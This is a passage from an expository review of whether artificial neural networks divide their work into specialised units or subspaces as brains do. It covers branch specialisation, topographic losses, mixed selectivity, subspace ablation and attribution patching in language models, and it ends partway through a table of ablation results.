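The monkey research suggests that a map of the visual field is innate, while the research with blind participants suggests that long-range connections are. The results conflict less on whether experience matters, because the blind participants had touched faces and heard voices all their lives, though they had never seen a face. Both results fit the idea that early connections make one region suitable for faces, and experience then makes it selective and separates it from its neighbours. Either way, the brain starts with a layout, while an ordinary artificial network starts with random weights and no positions for its units. This difference supports the physical view of where face areas form, but is weaker support for a physical account of why neurons become selective at all, since experience seems to cause much of that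 selectivity in brains too.

### Networks whose parts exchange little information

If physical limits cause specialisation, imposing similar limits on artificial networks should produce it. The simplest way to do this is to remove connections. Some image networks have parallel branches of layers that cannot exchange information until they rejoin. AlexNet's designers split its early layers into two branches only so that they could train it on two graphics processors. In the first layer, one branch nevertheless learned mostly detectors for black-and-white edges and patterns, and the other learned mostly detectors for colour.

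Voss and colleagues (2021), in *Branch Specialization*, found the same in deeper layers of InceptionV1, a network whose layers mostly have four branches. One layer has 256 units, of which 32 belong to its smallest branch. All nine of the layer's detectors that distinguish black-and-white from colour were in that branch. If a detector were equally likely to be any unit, its chance of falling there would be 32/256, or 1/8. For nine independent detectors, the chance is

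(1/8)⁹ = 1/134,217,728

Because two detectors cannot occupy the same unit, the chance is even lower, about 1 in 400 million. In the next layer, all 30 units for curves and related shapes were in a branch with 96 of the 480 units. By the same calculation, the chance of this is less than 1 in 10²⁰.

These numbers rule out random scatter, but they do not identify the cause. The smallest branches also have the widest filters, so their units take input from a larger part of the image, which might suit some features better. Voss and colleagues answer that the two layers are adjacent and contain similar features, so if filter width were all that mattered, the wide-filter branch in each layer should contain both colour and curve detectors. Each of these branches specialised in just one of them. They suggest a feedback loop instead, in which the early part of a branch learns to compute what the later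 part uses, and the later part learns to use what the early part computes, so that a small initial difference between branches grows.

Voss and colleagues then looked for the same division in layers without branches. They applied singular value decomposition, a method that finds the main patterns in a table of numbers, to the absolute values of the weights between the first two layers of InceptionV1. The strongest pattern separated colour units from black-and-white units, which tended to connect to different units in the next layer. The second strongest appeared to separate fine detail from coarse. This suggested that a network with more branches would also divide by level of detail, and a small network with four branches seemed to do so. The division into colour and black-and-white appeared whether the training pictures showed objects or places.

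On this evidence, the division of labour already existed, and cutting connections gave it a location. This counts against the claim that specialisation needs physical limits. In a comment published with the article, the neuroscientists Matthew Nolan and Ian Hawes point out that many of their colleagues would expect each cortical area to need its own developmental mechanism, whereas branches specialise without specific instructions. The important mechanisms may then be the ones that separate the pathways in the first place. Nolan and Hawes also stress that neurons' activation functions, which determine how they turn input into firing, are finely tuned between circuits and even within them, while in most artificial networks every unit in a layer has the same activation function.

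In *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, the first version of their study of modules, Béna and Goodman (2021) tested how separate the wiring of two parts of a network has to be before the parts take on different functions. They connected two groups of 100 units and gave each group a different handwritten digit. The network had to report one group's digit if both digits were odd or both even, and the other group's digit otherwise. The groups need to exchange only whether their digits are odd or even, so each could specialise in reading its own digit.

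Béna and Goodman varied *p*, the fraction of possible connections between the groups that actually existed, from a single connection in each direction to all 10,000. They measured how separate the wiring was with a standard index, which for two such groups is

*Q* = ½ × (1 − *p*) / (1 + *p*)

It runs from 0, when every connection exists, to 0.5, when the groups are isolated. They measured specialisation by comparing a group's score for its own digit with its score for the other group's digit, using the same difference-over-sum formula as the selectivity index. They obtained the scores in three ways: by retraining the output to read a digit from five units, by finding which weights a digit depended on, and by checking how much a group's activity changed when only one digit changed.

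Two of these measures of specialisation began to rise only when *Q* passed 0.49, where fewer than 1% of the possible cross-connections existed. The measure based on weights rose gradually, with little increase until *Q* was about 0.4. At *Q* = 0.35, the groups showed little or no specialisation, even though each had between five and six times as many connections within it as it received from the other. InceptionV1's branches fit this pattern, because they have no cross-connections until they rejoin. The 1% threshold comes from a very small network with an artificial task and is unlikely to apply directly to a brain. But the result shows that a wiring diagram with distinct modules is poor evidence that the modules do different things. In the later version of the study, Béna and Goodman add that a module's specialisation changes from moment to moment, depending on when information arrives and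 how much can pass between the modules.

Besides sparse wiring, a training objective can keep parts of a network from sharing information. Tomoda, Tsuda and Yamaguti (2025), in *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Optimization*, trained recurrent networks to do a task while minimising how much the activity of one group of units reveals about that of another. When the task was to remember two independent on-or-off settings, the groups took on clearly different functions, but their wiring became only moderately separate. The difference in function also appeared earlier in training than the difference in wiring. In these networks, at least, separate wiring looks more like a result of specialisation than its cause.

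### Networks that pay for distance

Topographic networks give every unit a position and add a training penalty that depends on that position. *Topographic Deep Artificial Neural Networks (TDANNs) predict face selectivity topography* (2019) describes an early example, which developed a map of face and object preferences similar to the one in the monkey temporal lobe. Most later models penalise differences in response between neighbouring units instead of measuring wiring length. *TopoLM* (2024), which applies this smoothness penalty to a language model, calls it an indirect but efficient way to shorten local wiring. The reasoning is that neurons with similar responses probably need to connect to one another, so placing them together shortens the connections.

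AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, extended the approach to a network that processes video, sound and text. They started from an existing model, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, arranged the units of all its layers on one flat sheet, and trained it further with the loss

total loss = task loss + 20 × spatial loss

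spatial loss = ½ × (1 − corr(*r*, *d*))

For each pair of units, *r* is the correlation between their responses to the training videos, and *d* is their proximity, equal to 1 / (1 + the distance between them). The outer correlation, corr, measures how closely *r* follows *d* across the pairs in a neighbourhood, and each training step averages the result over 100 neighbourhoods. The spatial loss is 0 if *r* rises perfectly linearly with *d*, and 1 if it falls perfectly linearly.

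Suppose three units sit in a row, one step apart. A and B respond alike (*r* = 0.9), while C has little in common with either (*r* = 0.1). In the order A, B, C, neighbours have a proximity *d* of 1/2 and the two end units 1/3. The correlation between *r* and *d* is 0.5, so the spatial loss is 0.25. In the order A, C, B, the similar units A and B are at the ends, so the correlation is −1 and the spatial loss is 1. Swapping B and C therefore adds 15 to the total loss.

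The resulting sheet had separate clusters for faces, scenes, objects, bodies and written words in its visual part, and for speech and voices in its auditory part. In its language part, AlKhamissi and colleagues found clusters for language, difficult arithmetic and reasoning about other people's minds. Nobody had given the network category labels or brain data. Across ten kinds of stimulus, the face cluster's responses correlated at 0.88 with those of the human fusiform face area. For the scene and word clusters, the correlations with the corresponding human areas were about 0.6 and were not statistically significant. When the researchers suppressed the most face-selective tenth of the visual units, the network lost almost all its ability to identify faces but still recognised most bodies, scenes and objects.

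The sheet also had a smooth map of the visual field, but no clear pinwheels, which are points in the visual cortex around which neurons with different preferences are arranged like the blades of a toy windmill. *Self-organized MT Direction Maps Emerge from Spatiotemporal Contrastive Optimization* (2026) describes a different network that did develop pinwheels after learning from moving images under a smoothness penalty. Its pinwheels were for the direction of motion, as in the monkey motion area MT. The paper explains them as a compromise between the task, which requires units for every direction, and the penalty, which pushes neighbouring units to respond to similar directions.

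To find out what the spatial loss contributed, AlKhamissi and colleagues trained a version of their model without it. That version matched the human areas' response profiles and predicted brain activity about as well, with scores of 0.740 against 0.742 for one part of the fusiform face area. But it lacked the clustering. On a measure of how tightly voice-selective units group together, it scored much lower than the topographic model, which was trained with the spatial loss and was indistinguishable from human brains. The spatial loss therefore determined where the selective units were, but had little effect on how selective they were or what they were selective for.

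The experiment was not designed to test whether a wiring cost can create selectivity. The original model had already learned from a vast amount of data before the sheet was added, and the further training rewarded the network for reproducing the original model's answers. AlKhamissi and colleagues note that training from scratch might give a different result. They also say that developmental gradients and the statistics of the input may shape cortical maps alongside wiring, and their model cannot separate these influences.

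Other studies suggest that spatial constraints change more than where functions are located. *Topographic Constraints Shape Brain-Like Component Structure in Auditory Models* reports that topographic constraints bring the main components of activity in sound networks closer to those recorded from the human auditory cortex. Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026), in *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, trained small vision transformers from scratch with a penalty on differences between the weights of neighbouring units. For each category, they took the 16 units that responded most and replaced their outputs for one picture with their outputs for a picture from that category. Without the penalty, this changed the network's scores 1.68 times as much as doing the same to 16 random units. With a strong penalty, it changed them 2.79 times as much.

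Single units were about as selective with the penalty (0.236 on a scale from 0 to 1) as without it (0.234). Accuracy fell from 61.2% to 59.6%. The 16 units were only 6% closer together than before, so "clusters" overstates how tightly they were grouped. Because the penalty makes neighbouring units more alike, the larger effect may come from units that now push the output in the same direction. This small study tested only one type of network, but if its result holds more widely, a wiring cost could make groups of units more important to particular functions without making individual units more selective.

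### Experts as a built-in division

Many large language models are designed to divide their work. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain several parallel blocks, called experts, and a small component called a router sends each piece of input to only a few of them. This saves computation because most of the weights are idle at any moment. The need to limit computation is one of the few resource constraints that artificial networks and brains share, but it affects how many blocks run rather than how far apart they are.

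Designers decide that there will be experts, but training usually determines what each one does. *Neural network task specialization via domain constraining* (2025) notes that load balancing, which keeps the router from overusing a few experts, can hinder specialisation. If 70% of the input is English and each of four experts has to take a quarter of the input, at least three of them must process English, even if one could have handled it well. Seol adds that the experts all have the same internal structure, unlike cortical areas. The existence of separate experts therefore doesn't show whether networks specialise as brains do, and researchers have to test what each expert does, as with Béna and Goodman's modules.

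### What specialisation without an energy cost answers

Supporters of the shared-task view can reply that specialisation does not require physical limits, because artificial networks specialise without limits on energy or wiring. Dobs and colleagues' image networks separated faces from objects, and Han and colleagues report a modular division of labour in ordinary language models. Many such networks do train with weight decay, which steadily shrinks all weights, but it limits the size of a connection regardless of its length.

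This answers the physical view if "grouped" means that the units are active together or that the same task needs them. It does not explain why neurons with the same function lie next to each other. Here the evidence from artificial networks supports the physical view, because their specialised units gathered in one place only after researchers had cut connections or penalised distance. The reply also does not rule out a role for physical constraints in the brain's own division of labour. Energy and wiring may have helped to produce specialisation in the brain even if a task alone is enough to produce it in an artificial network.

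## The view that single units are the wrong thing to compare

The weighted sum that a hidden unit computes can pick out a pattern spread over a hundred units as easily as the activity of a single unit. A neuron that adds up signals from many other cells can do much the same. So later stages can use a function that has no unit of its own. A search for face units could fail in a network that divides its work cleanly, or it could find units that the network can lose without harm, as Morcos and colleagues did. On this view, researchers should compare subspaces instead. A subspace is a set of directions in a layer's joint activity, and each direction may combine many units.

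### Why mixing helps a simple readout

Neurons in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, often respond to combinations of things, such as a particular picture during a particular task. According to *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches*, Rigotti and colleagues (2013) coined the term "mixed selectivity" for this. *Distributed processing of color and form in the visual cortex* reports that, in their study of monkeys doing a memory task, the neurons' joint activity had more dimensions (it took more numbers to specify) when single neurons responded to nonlinear mixtures of conditions than when they responded to one condition or to a linear mixture.

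Extra dimensions let a simple readout solve more problems. Suppose a monkey must press a lever for a red circle or a black square, but not for a red square or a black circle. This is an exclusive-or problem, because the monkey should press if the picture is red or square but not both. One neuron outputs 1 for red and 0 for black, and another outputs 1 for squares and 0 for circles. The readout multiplies the outputs by weights *w*₁ and *w*₂, adds the results, and triggers a press if the sum exceeds a threshold.

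No choice of weights works. The totals are *w*₁ for the red circle, *w*₂ for the black square, *w*₁ + *w*₂ for the red square and 0 for the black circle. The two pictures that call for a press have totals that add up to *w*₁ + *w*₂, and so do the two that don't. The first two totals therefore can't both be above the threshold while the other two are both below it. Adding a neuron that outputs the average of the first two doesn't help, because the readout could already compute that average. But a neuron that fires only for red squares solves the problem, with weights of 1, 1 and −2:

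| Picture | Colour neuron | Shape neuron | Mixed neuron | Total | Press? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Black square | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Red square | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | No |
| Black circle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |

There are 16 ways to divide four pictures into "press" and "don't press". The two specialised neurons support 14 of them, and adding the mixed neuron allows the other two. Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016) argue more generally that a linear readout of highly specialised neurons cannot produce many of the responses that depend on several variables at once. This flexibility requires more neurons. Ten yes-or-no variables have 1,024 combinations, and a readout that could divide them in every possible way would need 1,023 dimensions.

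It is less clear how much of the cortex works like this. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal* reports only limited nonlinear mixing in both areas. *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* found that some neurons in the monkey prefrontal cortex were selective only for a number or only for a decision, while others were selective for combinations. The decision was encoded in a low-dimensional subspace that was the same whichever numbers the monkey had compared.

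Mixing can also arise without learning. In *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex*, 99.9% of the 1,000 units in a randomly connected recurrent network had mixed selectivity. Finding mixed selectivity in a brain or a trained network is therefore weak evidence that evolution or training produced it. But Lindsay, Rigotti and colleagues (2014), in *Hebbian-inspired rewiring of a random network replicates pattern of selectivity*, found that random connections explain only part of the mixing in recordings from monkeys, so learning may explain some of the rest.

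### Packing features into too few units

Units in artificial networks also respond to unrelated things, and researchers call such units polysemantic. One proposed reason is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has units.

Suppose two units, whose outputs may be negative, have to represent text, wheels and dogs. Text changes the outputs by (1, 0), a wheel by (−0.5, 0.87) and a dog by (−0.5, −0.87), so the three directions are 120 degrees apart. To detect a feature, the next layer multiplies the two outputs by that feature's pair of numbers, adds the products and turns negative totals into zero. If a picture contains only a wheel, the total is 1 for wheels and −0.5 for text and dogs, so the next layer detects only the wheel. If text and a wheel appear together, the total for each is only 0.5. If all three appear, the outputs cancel and the next layer detects nothing.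 Superposition therefore works well only when few features are present at a time.

Mixed selectivity and superposition look the same to anyone who examines one unit at a time, but they use dimensions in opposite ways. The monkey's neurons used three dimensions for two variables, while this layer uses two dimensions for three features. The mixing also differs, because the layer's first unit only adds up contributions from text, wheels and dogs, and a sum doesn't help with an exclusive-or problem. To tell the two apart, an experimenter has to check whether a unit's response to one thing depends on the presence of another, and count the dimensions of the whole layer. A network could do both, storing features compactly in one layer and combining them nonlinearly in the next. So finding that a network's units are polysemantic doesn't show that they have the property that makes prefrontal neurons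 useful.

Units can also mix functions without gaining or losing dimensions, if a layer holds two separate signals along directions that don't line up with its units. In that case the mixing may have no purpose.

### How categorical neurons are in large recordings

Much of the older evidence for specialised neurons came from single electrodes. Liam Paninski, a neuroscientist at Columbia University, argues in The Transmitter's *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories* that this method can miss quieter neurons nearby that respond to a range of stimuli. Newer probes record many neurons at once, whatever they respond to.

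The International Brain Laboratory, a consortium of research groups, used such probes in 139 mice. The mice saw a stimulus on the left or right of a screen and turned a wheel to bring it to the centre. Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues (2025), in *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour*, report recordings from 279 brain areas, including 75,708 neurons that they could isolate well. When they held the mouse's choice and other variables constant, only 0.5% of neurons distinguished a stimulus on the left from one on the right. Even in the visual cortex, at most about 10% did, perhaps because many neurons there respond to other parts of the visual field. Signals about the upcoming movement, however, appeared almost everywhere.

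Joint activity was more informative than the activity of single neurons. When Meshulam and colleagues pooled the neurons of each region, again controlling for choice, activity differed significantly with the side of the stimulus in 104 regions. Some of this advantage is statistical, since pooling can reveal effects too weak to detect in one noisy neuron.

Posani, Wang and colleagues (*Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*, 2024) used these recordings to test whether neurons fall into types. They took 13,733 neurons from 43 regions of the cortex and estimated how strongly each one responded to eight variables, including the stimulus, the choice, the reward and the movement of the whiskers, which gave each neuron a profile of eight numbers. If a region contained specialists, their profiles would form clusters, with stimulus neurons in one and reward neurons in another. To rule out clusters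 that arise by chance, Posani and colleagues compared the real profiles with simulated ones that had the same averages and correlations but no clusters.

Within single regions, they found clusters only in a few primary sensory areas. Elsewhere the profiles varied continuously. When they combined regions, though, clusters appeared that followed the large-scale organisation of the cortex. They also estimated what share of the possible divisions of the experimental conditions a linear readout could make, as with the 16 divisions of the four pictures. In every region the share was over 90%, close to the maximum. They note that high dimensionality has a drawback, because low-dimensional activity is associated with better generalisation to new situations.

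Stefano Fusi, who co-led the study, accepts that specialised neurons exist but calls them exceptions in *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades*, the announcement by Columbia's Zuckerman Institute of the study's 2026 publication in *Nature*. Other neuroscientists point to prefrontal neurons in rats that track confidence and reward. According to The Transmitter, this finding comes from a 2019 study and was corroborated by another in 2021.

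The mouse results come from one fairly simple task, and a neuron that looks like a generalist there could be a specialist in something the task never required. Typical laboratory tasks limit how many dimensions anyone can observe, according to an essay on dimensionality in The Transmitter. The eight variables explained only 16% of the variation in a neuron's activity on average, although single trials are so noisy that no model would explain all of it. Nobody disabled any neurons, so the profiles measure only selectivity.

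These findings are compatible with the finding that 97% of the visually responsive neurons in a macaque face patch preferred faces. Posani (2026), in *Rarely categorical, highly separable neural representations along the cortical hierarchy*, stresses that whether neurons are categorical depends on scale, since they are across the cortex as a whole but rarely are within a region. The neurons of a face patch could all prefer faces and still vary continuously in how they respond to different ones. On this evidence, it often makes sense to ask which area of the brain serves a function, but often not which neuron does.

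### From clusters of units to shared motifs

Artificial networks allow a stricter test, because an experimenter can record every unit and disable any combination of them. Yang and colleagues (2019) trained recurrent networks on many tasks borrowed from animal experiments. As Saha and colleagues recount, they compared how much each unit's activity varied during two tasks, A and B:

fractional task variance = (variance in A − variance in B) / (variance in A + variance in B)

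A unit that varies only during task A scores 1, one that varies only during task B scores −1, and one that varies equally in both scores 0. In some of the networks, units fell into clusters that served different tasks, and disabling a cluster selectively impaired the tasks it served. But this depended on the units' activation function.

Saha and colleagues repeated the experiment with networks of 256 units and 11 tasks. They concentrated on two tasks that require different computations, responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus and reporting which of two stimuli is stronger. They counted a unit as specialised if its score was above 0.5 or below −0.5, meaning that it varied more than three times as much in one task as in the other. With softplus, a smooth curve whose output is always positive, 74% of units were specialised. With tanh, an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1, 30%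 were. Both kinds of network did every task with more than 95% accuracy, so learning the same tasks did not determine how specialised the units became.

The difference may arise because tanh is almost linear near zero. When an activation function is nearly linear, training does little to favour single units over combinations of them. Saha and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Yang and colleagues concluded that the tanh networks lacked modular structure. Driscoll and colleagues (2024) studied how the joint activity of units changes over time and found what they call shared dynamical motifs. A motif is a recurring pattern of activity that carries out one step of a computation, such as holding a direction in memory, and several tasks can reuse it. Driscoll and colleagues suggested that networks like these do have functional structure, but that it is "not aligned to unit axes", meaning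 that its parts don't correspond to single units.

### Three levels of modularity

Saha and colleagues turned that suggestion into something they could test. They define three levels of modularity, each less strict than the one before:

- **Unit-level modularity** means that two functions depend on separate sets of units.
- **Orthogonal modularity** means that the functions depend on separate subspaces once the experimenter rotates the layer's activity.
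- **Linear modularity** means that the functions separate after a reversible linear map, which, unlike a rotation, may stretch the activity and change its angles, within a limit.

A layer with two units shows how a rotation can hide a clean division. Suppose task A depends on a signal *a* and task B on a signal *b*, and the units' outputs are

*u*₁ = 0.8*a* + 0.6*b* and *u*₂ = −0.6*a* + 0.8*b*

The next layer recovers the signals as *a* = 0.8*u*₁ − 0.6*u*₂ and *b* = 0.6*u*₁ + 0.8*u*₂. If *a* is 10 and *b* is 5, the units output 11 and −2. To ablate a direction rather than a unit, the experimenter converts the outputs into *a* and *b*, sets one of them to zero and converts back:

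| Intervention | Unit outputs | Signal *a* | Signal *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11, −2 | 10 | 5 |
| Set unit 1 to zero | 0, −2 | 1.2 | −1.6 |
| Set unit 2 to zero | 11, 0 | 8.8 | 6.6 |
| Set *a* to zero | 3, 4 | 0 | 5 |
| Set *b* to zero | 8, −6 | 10 | 0 |

Ablating either unit disturbs both signals, so someone who tested only units would conclude that the two functions share a mechanism. Ablating either signal's direction removes that signal and leaves the other intact, which is a perfect double dissociation. The two directions here are at right angles, so a rotation can put each on its own axis. If they were 40 degrees apart, the experimenter would need a map that changes the angle between them.

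In the real networks, Saha and colleagues searched for the best map of each kind and ablated the resulting subspaces at every time step. They scored the result with a double dissociation index:

index = smaller of the two intended drops in accuracy − larger of the two unintended drops

Negative values count as zero. For the opposite-direction and stronger-stimulus tasks, the scores were:

| What they ablated | Softplus networks | Tanh networks |
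|---|---|---|
| Sets of units | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Subspaces after a rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Subspaces after a linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The index could reach 1 only if ablation made the network wrong every time. An answer counts as correct if it is within 36 degrees of the target on either side, so a network that picked directions at random would be right a fifth of the time. This puts the practical maximum at about 0.75 or 0.8. Relative to that maximum, the softplus networks divide these tasks almost completely and the tanh networks about 60% of the way, even though ablating sets of tanh units revealed no division.

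### Whether the search creates the separation

A linear map of 256 units contains 65,536 adjustable numbers. With that many, a search might find a separation in almost any activity, even if the separation plays no part in how the network works.

Saha and colleagues measured the effects of ablation on 500 trials per task that they had not used to fit the map, so a lucky fit to particular trials would not have carried over to them. The search also did not find a good map for every pair of tasks. For the stronger-stimulus task and the same task with a delay, the best score from any linear map was 0.05 in softplus networks and 0.00 in tanh networks. Scores were about the same for a version in which the network had to ignore some of the stimuli. These tasks share their central computation, so one would expect this result from Driscoll and colleagues' motifs.

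The most direct controls used a different set of networks, which received noisy evidence about motion and colour and had to report one or the other, depending on a context signal. In ten such networks, the learned maps had an average index of 0.26. Random maps that stretched the activity by the same amounts averaged 0.0009, and maps fitted to shuffled answers averaged 0.01. Saha and colleagues report no such controls for the 11-task networks, which produced the main figures, although the failures on related tasks are some reassurance.

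Ablation can also show whether a network uses the information found in its activity. In the motion-and-colour networks, Saha and colleagues found a single direction that explained 77% of the variation in the motion evidence, but removing it changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Removing the larger motion subspace cut accuracy on motion from 87% to 51%, about chance, while accuracy on colour fell only to 84%. The network therefore depends on something in that subspace.

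The division is still incomplete. When Saha and colleagues removed everything outside the motion and colour subspaces, accuracy on both tasks fell to about 72%, so the two functions also rely on shared or redundant activity. Rotations produced no separation in these networks, so the result depends on allowing the map to stretch. When fitting maps for the 11-task networks, the researchers kept the version with the largest estimated selective effects. This is a sensible way to look for a separation, but it gives the most favourable division rather than a typical one.

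The evidence from image and language models is weaker. For these models, Saha and colleagues only checked which inputs lay close together in each subspace, although the paper's abstract describes dissociations "under subspace ablation". In Swin-Base, an image transformer, they looked for one subspace for content (what a picture shows) and another for artistic style. With a linear map, a picture's nearest neighbours shared its style 16 times as often in the style subspace as in the content subspace. With a rotation the ratio was 7, and with sets of units it was 1.1, which is close to no separation. Randomly relabelled pictures gave no separation with any map, which suggests that the method finds structure already in the activity. In the ResNets, an older family of image networks, no kind of map separated content and style well. Saha and colleagues agree that the next step is to remove the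 content subspace and test whether the model can still judge texture.

### Syntax, meaning and brain damage

This view has most to offer on language, because the search for specialised parts has failed there in the brain too. Fedorenko and colleagues (2020) looked for voxels in the human language network that respond to syntax rather than word meaning, and found no reliable separation. Saha and colleagues also found none among the units of GPT-2 XL, a 2019 language model. They used a score that is 0 when two subspaces are equally good at matching sentences by grammar, and 1 when only the syntax subspace can do it. Subspaces made of sets of units scored 0, while those found with a rotation scored 0.85 and those found with a linear map scored 0.95. On the corresponding score for meaning, the figures were 0, 0.48 and 0.79. Saha and colleagues concede that meaning was partly an easy case, because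 paraphrases often share words.

They then used the subspaces to predict fMRI responses in the language network. The meaning subspace did better than the syntax subspace, but the model's full activity did best. This shows which information in the model predicts activity in the language network, but not how the brain arranges that information. Each voxel pools so many cells that we would expect this result whether syntax neurons and meaning neurons were finely interspersed or every neuron served both. Deciding between these possibilities would require recordings from many single neurons. A double dissociation would also require a way to disrupt a pattern of activity while leaving the cells in place.

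A stroke can't do that, because it destroys tissue, and in the two-unit example losing either unit damaged both functions. If the brain separated faces from objects only in this rotated form, localised damage should impair recognition of both. But some people with prosopagnosia can't recognise faces and can still recognise objects, and CK had the reverse pattern. So the brain seems to use separate tissue for faces, as the physical view would predict. Saha and colleagues point out that dedicated neurons save wiring, because later circuits need to connect only to them. A network that separates faces from objects only in subspaces could match the brain's division between them, but it would lack the physical separation that made brain damage informative about that division.

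## Whether trained networks divide their work as brains do

To find out whether trained networks divide their work as brains do, researchers have mainly ablated units in image networks that recognise faces and objects, and in language models that solve many kinds of problem.

### Faces and objects in one network

Dobs and colleagues asked whether the brain handles faces separately because that is the best way to recognise both faces and other things. They first trained some networks only on recognising faces and others only on recognising objects. Each kind did poorly at the other's task, so telling people apart evidently requires different features from telling objects apart.

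Dobs and colleagues trained a network on faces and objects together to see whether it would learn one richer set of features for both tasks. When they ablated the units that mattered most for each task, they found that the network had split into separate systems. MIT News' *An optimized solution for face recognition* reports that the early steps used general visual machinery and only the final stages were dedicated to faces, as in the brain. "We didn't build anything face-ish into our network," said Nancy Kanwisher, one of the researchers. She concluded that the brain has a separate face system because an optimised solution has one.

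The experiment shows that optimising a network for both tasks can be enough to separate them. It does not show whether the same pressure separated them in the brain, so it supports the first half of her reasoning better than the second.

Dobs and colleagues also tested other categories, including food and cars, and found segregation to varying degrees. The shared-task view can explain the variation, because some categories share more features with ordinary objects than others do. But a network can also develop separate units for a category, such as cars, that has no well-established area in most people's brains. What a network separates depends on its training, so a match with the brain is most informative when that training resembles what people learn to see.

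Later studies extend the argument without repeating the ablations. Gupta and Dobs (2025), in *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks*, trained networks on different combinations of face and object tasks to explain why people see faces in inanimate things. How the networks represented these illusory faces depended on whether they had been trained to sort objects. *A tale of two lexica* applies the same reasoning to words, and suggests that two brain pathways each have their own area for word forms because the pathways compute different things.

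Khosla and Wehbe trained networks to predict the responses of different brain areas. The network that predicted the fusiform face area identified faces better than those that predicted other areas, and better than a network trained on a visual task. The area's responses therefore seem to carry the information needed to identify a face, even though much of its selectivity remains when the training pictures contain no faces.

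### Estimating which units a task depends on

Language models are harder to test because they have so many units. Han and colleagues examined the hidden units in each layer's feed-forward block, and the smallest model they studied has 1,310,720 of them. Ablating these one at a time for dozens of tasks would take far too long, so they instead used attribution patching, which estimates the effect of every unit at once.

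The method needs pairs of problems that differ in one detail and have different answers. "The keys on the table" calls for "are", while "The key on the table" calls for "is". The experimenter runs both versions through the model and records each unit's output. Backpropagation then gives the gradient for each unit, which is how much the model's preference for "are" over "is" would change if that unit's output rose by 1. The score is

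attribution = (output on the original − output on the alternative) × gradient

Three invented units show what the formula picks out:

| Unit | Output for "keys" | Output for "key" | Gradient | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| B | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 |

Only unit A both responds differently to the two versions and affects the answer. Unit B is the most selective for plurals but doesn't affect the answer, and unit C strongly affects the answer but responds alike to both versions. A localizer of the kind used in brain research identifies the most selective units, so it would have picked B.

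The score estimates the effect of replacing the unit's output on one version with its output on the other. It assumes that the effect is proportional to the change in output, which is wrong wherever the model's response is nonlinear. It is also calculated for each unit separately, so it can miss units that compensate for each other. Han and colleagues therefore checked the results with real ablations.

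### Forty-six tasks in six language models

Han and colleagues compiled 46 tasks in four domains, each corresponding to one of the brain networks described earlier. Eight tasks tested language, such as choosing the right verb form or the plural of a made-up word. Twenty tested formal reasoning, including arithmetic, logic and the output of short computer programs. Nine tested physical reasoning, such as whether an object floats or sinks, and nine tested social reasoning, such as how someone feels after losing a competition. The six models were openly available, with 24 to 123 billion parameters (weights and biases). For each task, the researchers kept only the problems that a model answered correctly in both versions. They dropped the task for that model if it answered both versions correctly in fewer than 60% of pairs, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

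For each task, Han and colleagues summed each unit's attribution over the problems and kept the highest-scoring 0.1% of units (1,311 to 2,523, depending on the model). They compared the sets for two tasks with the Jaccard index, the number of units in both sets divided by the number in at least one. The index averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. These are raw values; the team rescaled the overlaps only for a diagram, which also omits the weaker links and so makes the domains look more separate than the averages do.

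Random sets would overlap far less. In the smallest model, a unit in one task's set would have a 0.1% chance of being in another's, so two random sets of 1,311 would share 1.3 units on average. Their Jaccard index would be

1.3 / (1,311 + 1,311 − 1.3) ≈ 0.05%

The overlap between domains is therefore about 60 times what chance would produce. For sets of this size, an index of 3.0% corresponds to 76 shared units, or 6% of each set, and 12.9% corresponds to about 300, or 23%. The overlap expected by chance is a little higher than calculated here, because the most important units lie mostly in the middle and later layers. But even random sets drawn from the same tenth of the network would have an index of only about 0.5%.

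So the domains are not completely separate. Tasks as different as adding numbers and judging whether a boat floats share a small set of important units, perhaps because both require following an instruction and producing an answer in the right form. Han and colleagues do not say what these shared units do. There is no comparable figure for people doing the same 46 tasks, so nobody knows whether 3.0% is more or less sharing than in a brain.

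The contrast between domains is also sharpest among the highest-scoring units:

| Share of units kept | Overlap within a domain | Overlap between domains | Random sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 0.025% |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 2.6% |

With 5% of units selected, tasks in the same domain overlap only 1.4 times as much as tasks in different domains. Han and colleagues reasonably infer that the most important units are the most specialised, and that a wider selection includes weaker, general-purpose ones. The overlap in the bottom row suggests that the model is not divided into four separate parts.

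The researchers also ran a clustering algorithm on the overlaps without labelling the tasks by domain. Its groups matched the four domains with a score of 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is what random grouping would give. The researchers had set the number of groups to four, so the result is stronger evidence for the boundaries between the domains than for their number. The pattern of overlaps was similar in all six models.

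### What the models lose under ablation

Han and colleagues then ablated the top 0.1% of units for one task and tested the model on another, for all 2,070 ordered pairs of different tasks. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks were in the same domain, and by 2.5 points when they were not.

| Domain whose units they ablated | Loss on other tasks in that domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
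|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

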